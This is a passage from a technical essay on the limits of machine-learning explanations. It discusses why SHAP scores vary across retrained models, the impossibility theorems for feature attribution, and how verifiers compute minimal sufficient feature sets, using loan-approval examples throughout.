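They suggest, for example, that a rejected applicant's notice should name income and the debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors. If the deployed model relied only on income, that notice could lead the applicant to pay off debts for nothing. Elsewhere they distinguish explaining one model from explaining the whole population of models. They advise anyone debugging a deployed model to report that model's own scores with a warning, and a rejected applicant needs the same information.

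The lender could make a tie true of the model by making decisions with the average of the trained models. Shapley values are linear, so the average of several models' Shapley values is the Shapley value of their averaged output. For example, the average of f = x1 and f = x2 is (x1 + x2)/2, which gives each column half the credit. DASH averages the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs, so this identity doesn't always hold for it. The lender could also penalise large squared weights during training. A linear model with two equal columns then minimises the penalty by giving them equal weights.

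Reporting one score for the pair takes less work. Removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output by 1 in both models, so the explanation "the two income columns together contribute 1" is faithful to both and stays the same after retraining. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting totals for correlated groups. The total doesn't show which column the model uses, but retraining changes that anyway.

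### Do neural networks behave the same way?

The theorem applies to neural networks whenever training can produce both orders. Caraker and colleagues expect this because standard random initial weights don't favour any input, but they don't prove that training must then make one feature dominant.

One paper trained 20 small networks on the breast cancer data and explained them with Kernel SHAP. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) were unstable. To check whether SHAP's own sampling was responsible, the paper also explained one fixed network 20 times with different background rows. Only 47 pairs were unstable with 50 background rows, and 18 with 200, so most of the instability came from the networks. However, the experiment covers only one dataset with 569 rows, and the paper doesn't give the networks' accuracies. If some networks predicted much worse than others, they wouldn't belong to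 the same Rashomon set, which contains models that perform about equally well.

The size of the dataset probably matters. Hwang and colleagues used separate random seeds for training and for SHAP's background rows. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background did on their two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, but the background mattered more on the two with about 45,000 rows.

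Linear regression shows one reason more data can help. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the difference between their estimated weights has a variance of about 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)) across samples of n rows, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose σ is 1, ρ is 0.98 and the true weights differ by 0.1. The estimated weights then rank the features in the wrong order in about 38% of samples of 1,000 rows, but in only about 2% of samples of 45,000 rows. If ρ is 1, as in the income example, no amount of data is enough to determine the order.

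The results for a language model depend heavily on how the alternative models are made. Caraker and colleagues made ten variants of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding random noise to its attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. When they ranked words by the attention each word received, 88% of the pairs of neighbouring words were unstable. The figure was only 14.5% when they instead fine-tuned DistilBERT five times to classify film reviews, using a different random seed each time.

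Caraker and colleagues say that the noisy variants represent the full Rashomon set, but they don't show that these variants still predict well. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary retraining, although all five runs started from the same pre-trained network, which probably made them more alike. They call the experiment suggestive and don't claim that the theorem covers attention.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) supports the same conclusion for tabular data. It finds a correlation of 0.552 between the SHAP explanations of different neural networks on the COMPAS reoffending data. Explanations of tree models agree more closely with one another, as do those of linear models.

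In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) tested networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers one stop at a time, under constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi trained each of six designs four times, with different random seeds, and used gradients to find which stop mattered most to each choice. For two networks of the same design, the gradients identified the same stop only 50% to 52% of the time. They identified the same kind of information as most important, such as location or delivery times, 63% to 99% of the time.

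Agreement of 50% is much better than chance, since two random picks from 50 customers would match 2% of the time. But it is hard to interpret, because Afifi doesn't report whether the two networks chose the same next stop. If they chose different stops, their explanations should differ. The overlap between the top three stops and the agreement about the best alternative were also close to 51% for all six designs. These similar figures might mean the networks made the same choice about half the time, in which case the explanations would be more reproducible than they look.

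The higher agreement about kinds of information fits the income example, where the pair's score is stable but the individual scores are not. But with only four kinds, some of the agreement is due to chance. If one kind made up 90% of each network's picks, the networks would agree at least 81% of the time even if their picks were unrelated.

Broad summaries of image explanations can stay stable when a model is retrained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how different models rank the regions of an image to detect networks that rely on irrelevant cues. Heat maps can vary with the training seed, but the main correlations between rankings hardly changed for two standard image networks. This supports conclusions about the networks' general behaviour more than any single heat map.

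### What is the explanation about?

Whether instability under retraining is a fault depends on what someone wants to explain: this model, the training procedure that produced it, or the part of the world the data describe. The table shows how the three differ for the two income columns.

| What one wants to explain | Correct scores for x1 and x2 | What a change after retraining means |
|---|---|---|
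| This model | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, depending on the model | The new model works differently |
| The training procedure | 1/2 and 1/2 on average, if it favours neither column | A single model is a poor guide to the procedure |
| The world | The data can't settle this | The data fit more than one account |

If an explanation is meant to describe one particular model, it is not at fault for changing after retraining. Caraker and colleagues overlook this when they say that, if a postcode stands in for race and is correlated with income, the result of a discrimination audit depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the postcode. The seed changes the result by changing which feature the model relies on. An auditor can still get a definite answer about whether the deployed model uses the postcode, although that answer may not hold for the next version.

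Variation between models is informative about the training procedure. In a simulation with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of rejected applicants would get a different main reason from at least one of the models. A lender should know this before it tells applicants that its system generally gives the most weight to salary. For a general claim like this, it is appropriate to average explanations across models, ideally with a report of how much the models vary.

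A scientist might train a network to predict a disease and read the explanation of its predictions as evidence about the disease's causes. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference isn't justified even if the network is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. Accuracy measures how well the network's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Neither shows whether the network reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes in the world.

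A feature can receive a high importance score every time a network is retrained without causing the outcome it helps predict. For example, a network can predict storms from a barometer, and every retrained copy may give the barometer the highest score, but moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. Averaging the scores over many such networks would make the wrong causal conclusion look more secure.

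Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test against established theory or by experiment. One could object that a model's accuracy would be evidence about causes if it were also measured on experiments that change one feature at a time. Oh and Jin would count such experiments as outside evidence, so the disagreement is partly about words. Either way, the ordinary test data that most researchers use are not enough to support conclusions about causes.

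An experiment can settle the question by breaking the correlation between the features. If experimenters set x1 and x2 independently, f = x1 and f = x2 no longer make similar predictions, and at least one of them drops out of the Rashomon set. Weakening the correlation without removing it helps much less. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula under which an experiment that leaves a correlation of 0.9 needs 100 times as many observations as one that leaves none.

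## Are there limits that no explanation method can avoid?

The conflict that Caraker and colleagues proved arises only when equally good models rank correlated features differently. Explaining one fixed model with uncorrelated features avoids it. Two other results, which concern what a reader can infer about a model from a local explanation, still apply even if every score is exact.

### Would a higher income help?

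Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a credit score, and SHAP assigns her income an attribution of 1/3. She wants to know whether earning a little more would raise her score. The positive attribution does not show that it would, although it is easy to read it that way.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at questions like hers. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

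- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem treats the reader's task as a hypothesis test. The reader sees only the scores and must say whether some statement about the model near the input x is true, such as "the output rises when income rises slightly". Sensitivity is the probability that she says yes when the statement is true, and specificity is the probability that she says no when it is false. Each is measured on the model where she does worst. A reader who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks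 easily are, no way of reading the scores gets the sum above 1.

One feature is enough to see why. Let income x run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely in the baseline, and put the applicant at 0.5. Here are three models she might be facing:

- Model A rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.6, then falls to 0 at x = 1.
- Model B is the mirror image of A, with its peak at x = 0.4.
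- Model C rises to 5/6 at x = 0.4, stays there until x = 0.6, then falls to 0 at x = 1.

All three consist of straight pieces, so a small ReLU network can compute each of them exactly.

| Model | Output at 0.5 | SHAP score | Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | Gradient | Output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 5/3 | 1 |
| B | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | −5/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |

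Each model has an average output of 1/2, so SHAP returns 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 for each one. A higher income helps under A, hurts under B and makes no difference under C. No lender would want to use B, but the applicant can't rule it out from her explanation.

The general proof works the same way, using a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. Linearity lets us treat each feature separately, and completeness makes its score equal to its function's value at x minus that function's average. Whatever the function does close to x, we can raise or lower it further away until its average, and therefore the score, has the required value. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though the statement is true for one and false for the other. If the reader says yes with probability p on seeing those scores, her sensitivity is at most p and her specificity is at most 1 − p.

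More computing time makes no difference, since 1/3 is already the exact Shapley value. A cap on how steeply the output can change (a Lipschitz bound) doesn't remove the limit by itself either, because none of the three models has a slope steeper than 2.5.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they are not complete. The gradients in the table differ between the three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can succeed where SHAP fails. But the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Under model A, the gradient at 0.5 is positive, yet raising income by 0.2 moves it past the peak, and the output falls to 0.75.

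### Running the model instead

A much simpler way to answer the applicant's question is to run the model at x = 0.6 and compare the outputs. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task, such as finding a change that would help an applicant or checking whether a model responds to a feature it ought to ignore, and then evaluating the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. They prove a guarantee for this approach and say it takes about 20,000 evaluations in one setting.

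In their credit experiments, Hwang and colleagues allowed SHAP about 100,000 model evaluations per borrower. SHAP uses them to compute an average over the background data, which isn't what the applicant asked about.

Direct evaluation works well for testing a specific change or estimating the share of nearby inputs with some property, but badly for checking a claim about every nearby input. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. If the model has one feature, five evenly spaced evaluations are enough to know its output to within 0.1 everywhere between 0 and 1. With ten features, a grid with the same spacing has 5^10 points, or nearly ten million.

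The theorem alone can't show how networks behave after ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues note at the start of their experiments that training may give models structure that the theorem ignores. They conclude that once someone has defined the task, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many more complex attribution methods. I would give this practical conclusion more weight than the comparison with a coin toss, because it holds even for networks whose SHAP scores carry some information.

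### What counts as information?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation gives its reader any substantial information about the model beyond the prediction. By not choosing a more specific question, they try to answer the possible objection that Bilodeau and colleagues picked the wrong ones, and that a SHAP score might be informative about something else.

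Faithfulness doesn't guarantee this. An "explanation" that merely repeats the output is perfectly faithful and perfectly useless.

The definition starts from a set of functions that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. Learning the prediction at x rules out every function with a different output at x. Learning the explanation also rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if ruling out these additional functions makes the remaining set less complex.

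They can't measure complexity by counting, because both sets are usually infinite. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise:

R = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σi f(xi) ]

The complexity of a set of functions measures how well its members can match random labels. Each of n random inputs x1, …, xn gets a label σi of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the function whose outputs agree best with the labels is chosen from the set. The complexity is that best agreement, averaged over many repetitions. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1, and a set containing a single function has a complexity of 0. For the set of constant functions with n = 2, the best agreement is 1 when the two labels are the same and 0 when they differ, so the complexity is 1/2.

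For straight lines, a gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. Only one line through a given point has a given slope, so the gradient reduces the complexity to 0.

Small wiggles are enough to destroy this. Compare f(x) = x with

h(x) = x − 0.001 × sin(2000(x − 0.5))

The functions f and h never differ by more than 0.001, and both equal 0.5 at x = 0.5. But at that point f has slope 1 and h has slope −1. If the reader can't rule out wiggles like this, the gradient may describe only the wiggle.

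Günther and colleagues extend the argument to all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The argument starts with any function that fits a set of random inputs and labels well and has the right output at x. The random inputs almost certainly don't include x, so a small gap around x contains none of them. Inside the gap, we can bend the function until its gradient at x matches the explanation. This doesn't change the outputs at the random inputs, so the function fits them as well as before and the complexity doesn't fall. The gradient excludes some functions, but those that remain can still have any output in the allowed range at any other input.

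Knowing the training data wouldn't help either. The bend can avoid the training points in the same way that it avoids the random ones.

### SHAP and deep decision trees

Günther and colleagues concede that the result for gradients looks rather obvious in hindsight, since a gradient depends only on a tiny neighbourhood of the input. They prove that SHAP reveals no more than gradients do for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it averages over inputs from the whole space.

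The SHAP scores at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a random input almost never shares an exact value with x. A deep tree can enclose each random input in a leaf so small that it contains nothing sharing a value with x and hardly affects the average. The tree can therefore fit any random labels, while the rest of it still produces the required scores.

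The same holds for additive models whose parts are deep trees, even though SHAP did very well on additive models in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests. The two results are consistent because SHAP may report exactly what an income of 30,000 contributed, but a deep tree can give 30,001 a completely different contribution.

### What restores the information

One can restrict the model or require more of the explanation. The table lists the main cases, including two kinds of explanation that don't use scores. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and debt below 5,000", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different decision.

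| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
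| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

For gradients, a limit on slope isn't enough, because the slope of h never leaves the range from −1 to 3. The gradient must also change slowly. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, then moving a distance t in the direction of the gradient changes the output by at least

t × (length of the gradient) − βt²/2

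The output is therefore certain to rise for any t below twice the gradient's length divided by β. The rounded version of g from the discussion of small input changes has a β of 5. Its gradient at (0.5, 0.5, 1) has length 0.71, which guarantees a rise for any distance up to 0.28. The function h has a β of 4,000, and the guarantee at x = 0.5 covers a distance of 0.0005. The original g has a sharp bend, so no finite β applies to it.

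The anchors and nearest counterfactuals in the table are informative without any limit on the function's complexity because they apply to a whole region of inputs. If the nearest counterfactual is at distance 2, every input closer to x than that gets the same decision as x. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since these explanations are informative even for functions that are not simple.

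The region needs some width. The rule "g is 1 when x1 is exactly 1" is true for x2 and x3 between 0 and 1, but if the inputs are continuous, x1 is almost never exactly 1 in a random input. The rule "g is 1 when x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 is at least 0.1" covers 9% of the inputs between 0 and 1.

A developer can also attest that a feature attribution's scores change no faster than a stated rate within a stated distance of the input x. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with such an attestation is informative even if nothing else is known about the model except a limit on its slope. The attestation resembles the Lipschitz ratio, but it must hold throughout the region, not just at the inputs someone tested.

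*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how auditors or groups of users can check explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received and looking for inconsistencies. It derives bounds on how many queries this takes. The number can be large. If ten independent features are spread evenly over their ranges, a region spanning a tenth of each range contains one applicant in ten billion, so two applicants would almost never share one. An auditor who can run the model freely could sample inputs inside the region, but only a proof covering all of it, the subject of the next section, rules out exceptions.

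### Are trained networks like the worst case?

Both results let an adversary choose the model. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the reader's success on the least favourable model in the class. Günther and colleagues use a complexity measure that allows the function to be chosen after the random inputs and labels are known. In practice, developers choose a model by training it, before anyone asks for an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but no proof of this kind can establish which models training produces.

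For anchors, it matters a great deal whether the model is fixed before the applicants are drawn. Suppose a rule covers 9% of applicants and the model approves all of them. For a set of trees that could otherwise fit any labels, the rule lowers the complexity from 1 to 0.955, because the trees can no longer match the negative labels that fall inside it. If the model approves only 99% of those applicants, the complexity stays at 1, because a deep tree can place its few exceptions exactly where the negative labels fall. But the lender's tree was fixed in advance, so a random applicant who satisfies the rule still has a 99% chance of approval.

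Contrary to what Günther and colleagues say, one can in practice deduce "tangible information" from an explanation that is uninformative by their definition. The 99% rule is one example. Another is the counterfactual "You would be approved with an income of 42,000 and everything else unchanged." It is uninformative by their definition if the model could be any deep tree, yet an applicant who can reach exactly that income has learned what she needs. An informative explanation isn't necessarily useful either, because a flawless rule covering one applicant in a billion counts as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

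They also answer the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They argue that explanation methods examine the model's behaviour at other inputs, so the scores must narrow down how the model could behave there, and that one should judge a method by what its explanations reveal together. This is a reasonable way to assess a method, but it doesn't show that a correct account of a single decision has no value.

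The limits still matter for regulation. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would be suitable unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. A rejected applicant who can't inspect the model does have to consider that it may be an unfavourable one, particularly if the lender has an interest in how its decisions look.

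The most direct evidence that trained networks are far from the worst case would come from running the hypothesis test on many ordinary networks. Researchers would fix a question beforehand, such as whether raising a feature by a tenth of its range raises the output, predict the answers from the scores, and then check them by running the networks. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of someone who knows the subject but hasn't seen the scores, because a method shouldn't get credit for what anyone could guess, such as that more income usually helps a loan application.

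Measuring curvature would also be useful, though measurements at sampled points wouldn't be conclusive, because they could easily miss the wiggle in h between two samples. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate and have low curvature, so simplicity in this sense needn't reduce performance much, but those networks were designed to have low curvature. They also note that the gradients of ordinary image networks often look noisy, while people can often interpret the gradients of networks trained to resist small perturbations. This fits their theory, but mainly shows that it is plausible.

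*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) argues that exact Shapley values and LIME both credit features that are locally irrelevant, even when all features are independent. Take a simple model that outputs x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. If absent features are averaged over all eight binary inputs, the exact Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 at (1, 1, 1) are 0, 3/8 and 1/8. x3 gets credit although it can't affect the output while x1 is 1, and x1, which determines which feature counts, gets none. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the inputs into regions and computing importance within each. In the region where x1 is 1, the output is simply x2, so x3 would get no credit. But x1 is constant there and would get none either, so the reader also has to be told how the region was chosen.

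## How can a set of features be proved sufficient for a decision?

The proof that x1 alone is a sufficient feature set for g was short enough to do by hand. For larger networks, programs called verifiers can find such proofs. The resulting explanation is a list of features without scores.

Let x be the input, D the domain (all the inputs that the proof must cover) and S a set of features. S is sufficient for the decision at x if

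for every x′ in D: if x′ has the same values as x on S, then x′ gets the same decision as x.

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small set. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, were the first to compute minimal sets for neural networks by abduction, reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would explain it. Researchers therefore call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

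A minimal sufficient set is not always the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which {x2, x3} is minimal, because neither feature is sufficient alone, but {x1} is also sufficient.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and remove those that the guarantee doesn't need:

1. Fix every feature at its present value.
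2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in the domain, together with any features freed earlier.
3. Run a verifier to find out whether the decision can now change.
4. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If it can't, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn.

Take g at (1, 1, 1), let each feature range from 0 to 1, and let the decision be "g is at least 1/2". Testing the features in the order x1, x2, x3 gives:

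| Feature tested | Features free during the test | Lowest output of g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 1 | x1 stays free |
| x2 | x1 and x2 | 0, at (0, 0, 1) | x2 stays fixed |
| x3 | x1 and x3 | 1 | x3 stays free |

The explanation is {x2}. If we test x2 before x1, it is {x1}. No order returns a set containing x3.

One pass through the features is enough, because the algorithm keeps a feature only after finding a counterexample, and freeing more features later can't remove that counterexample. Finding a minimal set therefore takes n checks for n features, whereas finding the smallest set can take exponentially many. Each counterexample also shows how the input would have to change to reverse the decision, as (0, 0, 1) does here for x1 and x2. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) reports one such counterfactual for every feature it keeps.

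### How a verifier checks a whole region

The kind of check that takes the least computation follows a range of values through the network, layer by layer. If x2 is 1 and x1 can be anything from 0 to 1, then 1 − x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 0. ReLU turns this whole range into 0, so g is 1. If x1 and x2 are both free, 1 − x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and the bounds only show that g is between 0 and 1. They don't prove that g is always at least 1/2, which is false in this case.

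Interval bounds can also fail to prove a true statement. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The first neuron is at most 1.2 and the second at most 0.5, so interval bounds limit their sum to 1.7. But the first reaches its maximum only when x2 is 0.5 and the second only when x2 is 0.2, so they can't both peak at once, and their sum never exceeds 1.4.

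Branching recovers the exact answer. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0, and the network is linear once we know which of these every ReLU does. In the example, the first ReLU always passes its input on, so only the second needs two cases:

- If x1 is at least x2, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 1.4.
- If x1 is less than x2, the sum is x1 + x2, which is less than 1.

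If k ReLUs could each be either on or off, a verifier may have to check up to 2^k cases, or about a million for k = 20. It can skip many of them when the bounds already settle the answer, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all such networks. Ignatiev and colleagues give each ReLU an on/off variable and leave the branching to general-purpose optimisation software.

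A verifier that uses only bounds is faster but cannot always determine whether a feature can be removed. When it can't, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature, so the set may be larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Using bounds alone reduced the average time from 175 to 106 seconds but increased the explanation from 181 to 331 pixels.

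### Larger networks and faster proofs

The first networks tested were tiny. Ignatiev and colleagues used one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on tables with 9 to 32 features, where a minimal set took a fraction of a second on average and contained about 60% of the features. Their digit networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 3, but an explanation still took 53 seconds and contained 64% of the pixels. The researchers found no smallest set for any digit within an hour.

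VeriX, a program by Wu and colleagues, proves a weaker statement, in which each free pixel can change by at most ε from its present value rather than take any value. It also tests the pixels in a better order, starting with those that affect the output least when changed individually. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels for a fully connected digit network, compared with 294 for a random order.

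Testing pixels in batches also saves time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a later version of the program. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, it splits the remaining pixels in two, tries to free all of one half together, and divides that half further only if the attempt fails. This gives the same result as one-by-one deletion with fewer checks.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up each check by running it on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and replace the exact output with a range wide enough to cover the resulting error. A set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is then sufficient for the original. If a check fails, they try the counterexample on the original network. If it doesn't change the decision there, the merging was too coarse, so they split some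 of the merged neurons and repeat the check.

Merging neurons reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for a digit network with more than 1,000 hidden neurons, and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for a network for small colour photographs with over four million weights. Explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours, down from six and a half.

The gain was much larger for a network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. Bassan and colleagues' method took 36 seconds, compared with 8,815 for VeriX. The two programs use different verifiers, so merging may explain only part of the difference.

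FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many features in one step. This needs care, because features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together. In g, we can free x1 or x2 but not both. FAME gets round this with a budget, which it derives from a linear bound on the output. For g, one such bound is

g(x1, x2, x3) ≥ (x1 + x2)/2

for all inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 1, 1) the right-hand side is 1, which exceeds the required 1/2 by 1/2, so the budget is 1/2. Freeing x1 can lower the bound by 1/2, freeing x2 can also lower it by 1/2, and freeing x3 costs nothing. We can therefore free x1 and x3 together in one step, but not x1 and x2. After each batch, FAME recomputes the bounds with a limit on how many further features can vary at once. This makes the bounds tighter and often allows more features to be freed.

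On a small convolutional digit network, FAME followed by VeriX+ produced explanations of 114 pixels in 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels in 57 seconds for VeriX+ alone. The combination gave smaller explanations on three of the four networks tested, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The exception was a fully connected network for traffic signs, where adding FAME cut the time from 56 to 9 seconds but increased the explanation from 313 to 333 pixels.

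FAME also explained a small residual network with five convolutional layers, for which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME's batches freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes, leaving 548 in the explanation. The reported average for the full procedure is only 241 freed pixels, which is puzzling because the remaining steps should only free more. Perhaps the two averages cover different images.

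Gomes and colleagues return to the stronger guarantee, in which free features can take any value. They compute interval bounds first and run the optimisation software only if the bounds are inconclusive. They also use the bounds to find ReLUs that are always on or always off, and remove the on/off variables for those ReLUs. For a digit network with six layers of eight neurons, the average time per image fell from 459 to 126 seconds. With four layers of eight neurons, it rose from 73 to 122 seconds because the extra work took more time than it saved. The optimisation software accounted for almost none of the 126 seconds, so a more efficient way of computing the bounds might help considerably.

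The table shows the results for handwritten digits. The networks, computers and permitted changes differ, so the times don't amount to a ranking.

| Method | Network | Change allowed in a free pixel | Pixels in explanation (of 784) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | One layer of 15 or 20 neurons, two digits only | Any | 501 | 53 s |
| Wu and colleagues | Fully connected | 5% | 181 | 175 s |
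| Bassan and colleagues | Layers of 200 neurons | 1% | 204 after 100 s | 122 s to finish |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with VeriX+ | Two layers of 10 neurons | 5% | 224 | 14 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with VeriX+ | Small convolutional network | 5% | 114 | 34 s |
| Gomes and colleagues | Six layers of 8 neurons | Any | Not reported | 126 s |

### Which minimal set?

A proof removes sampling error, but there can still be more than one correct explanation. {x1} and {x2} are both correct explanations of g, and the algorithm returns whichever of the two features it tests later. Some decisions have many minimal sets. Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly when at least 10 of its 20 binary inputs are 1. If all 20 inputs are 1, any 10 of them form a minimal set, so there are 184,756 possible explanations.

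In images of digits, the order in which pixels are tested visibly changes the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues first tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the explanations consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the picture. They admit that these explanations are logically correct but give no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. When they tested the dark pixels first, or those far from the centre, they got different explanations of the same decision.

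The ordering rule of Wu and colleagues is sensible and usually produces smaller sets. But it resembles occlusion, which scores x1, x2 and x3 all 0 at (1, 1, 1), so for g the rule gives no reason to test one before another. Boumazouza and colleagues object that choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which the explanation was supposed to reveal. FAME doesn't need an order for its batches, but its answer isn't unique either, because in g, x1 and x2 use the same amount of the budget and only one of them fits.

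The order of testing matters if the person choosing it has an interest in the result. Suppose g approves loans, x1 means a high income and x2 means an address in a favoured district. A lender could test x2 first and tell the applicant that her income was enough. That would be true, since she would have been approved wherever she lived, but it wouldn't reveal that the lender approves other people because of their address.

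The best reply is to compute more than one set. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their method can list as many as the user wants. The complete list for g shows that x1 and x2 each appear in a minimal set and that x3 appears in none. But a complete list for a network like the one with 20 inputs would be useless to a reader.

### Why are the sets so large?

An explanation that contains 64% of an image hardly simplifies anything. In nine of the twelve tables that Ignatiev and colleagues tested, at least one row had an explanation containing every feature. Finding the smallest set instead of a minimal one doesn't help much. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, it reduced the average explanation from 11.4 features to 9.4, but increased the average computation time from 0.06 seconds to 2.9.

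A large set may sometimes be the correct explanation. For a handwritten 2, Wu and colleagues' explanation included black background pixels as well as the white strokes, because turning some of those black pixels white could have changed the 2 into a 0 or a 3. A heat map that highlighted only the strokes would be easier to read but would leave out part of what the decision depends on.

I find this reply convincing for a table with ten columns but less so for images. The guarantee has to hold against the worst possible combination of changes to hundreds of pixels, and an image network can be sensitive to combinations that would never occur in a real picture. The size of the set then reflects the network's vulnerability to deliberate attacks more than its reasons for an ordinary decision.

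### What should the other features be allowed to do?

Unnatural inputs can make an explanation larger than it needs to be. Suppose the lender with two identical income columns uses the model (x1 + x2)/2 and approves applicants who score at least 3/4. For an applicant with x1 = x2 = 1, knowing x1 is enough, because x2 always equals x1. But if the verifier can set x2 to 0, the output falls to 1/2, so the explanation must include both columns.

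Whether this is a fault depends on what the lender wants to guarantee. If clerks sometimes mistype one column, the combination x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 can occur, and the larger set is the right answer. If it can't occur, the lender can give the verifier the extra condition x1 = x2. This works for simple rules about tables, but nobody can write down a comparable condition that picks out exactly the images that look like photographs.

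Limiting each free feature to a small change, as VeriX does, excludes most of the strange images but also weakens the claim. If each feature of g can move by at most 1/2 from (1, 1, 1), then x1 + x2 can't fall below 1, and g always equals 1. The minimal sufficient set is therefore empty, although x1 and x2 still produce the output. Wu and colleagues also found that no pixel of a handwritten 0 needed fixing when the limit was 1%. Boumazouza and colleagues leave images with empty sufficient sets out of their averages.

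The size of the explanation therefore depends heavily on the limit. When Bassan and colleagues raised the limit from 0.7% to 1.2% of the brightness range, the average explanation of a digit grew from 59 to 219 pixels. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues used a limit of 0.5%, about one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. With limits this small, the pixels in an explanation are guaranteed to fix the decision only if the rest of the image stays almost exactly as it is.

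Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest limit at which it can be freed. This is more informative than showing a single set at one limit, and it shows readers that the limit was a choice.

### No measure of importance

A sufficient set doesn't show how much each of its features matters. Suppose a model approves an applicant when x1 + x2/10 is at least 1.05. For one applicant, both features equal 1, and either could fall to 0. The sum is 1.1, and setting either feature to 0 brings it below 1.05. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x1, x2}, which doesn't show that x1 has ten times the weight of x2.

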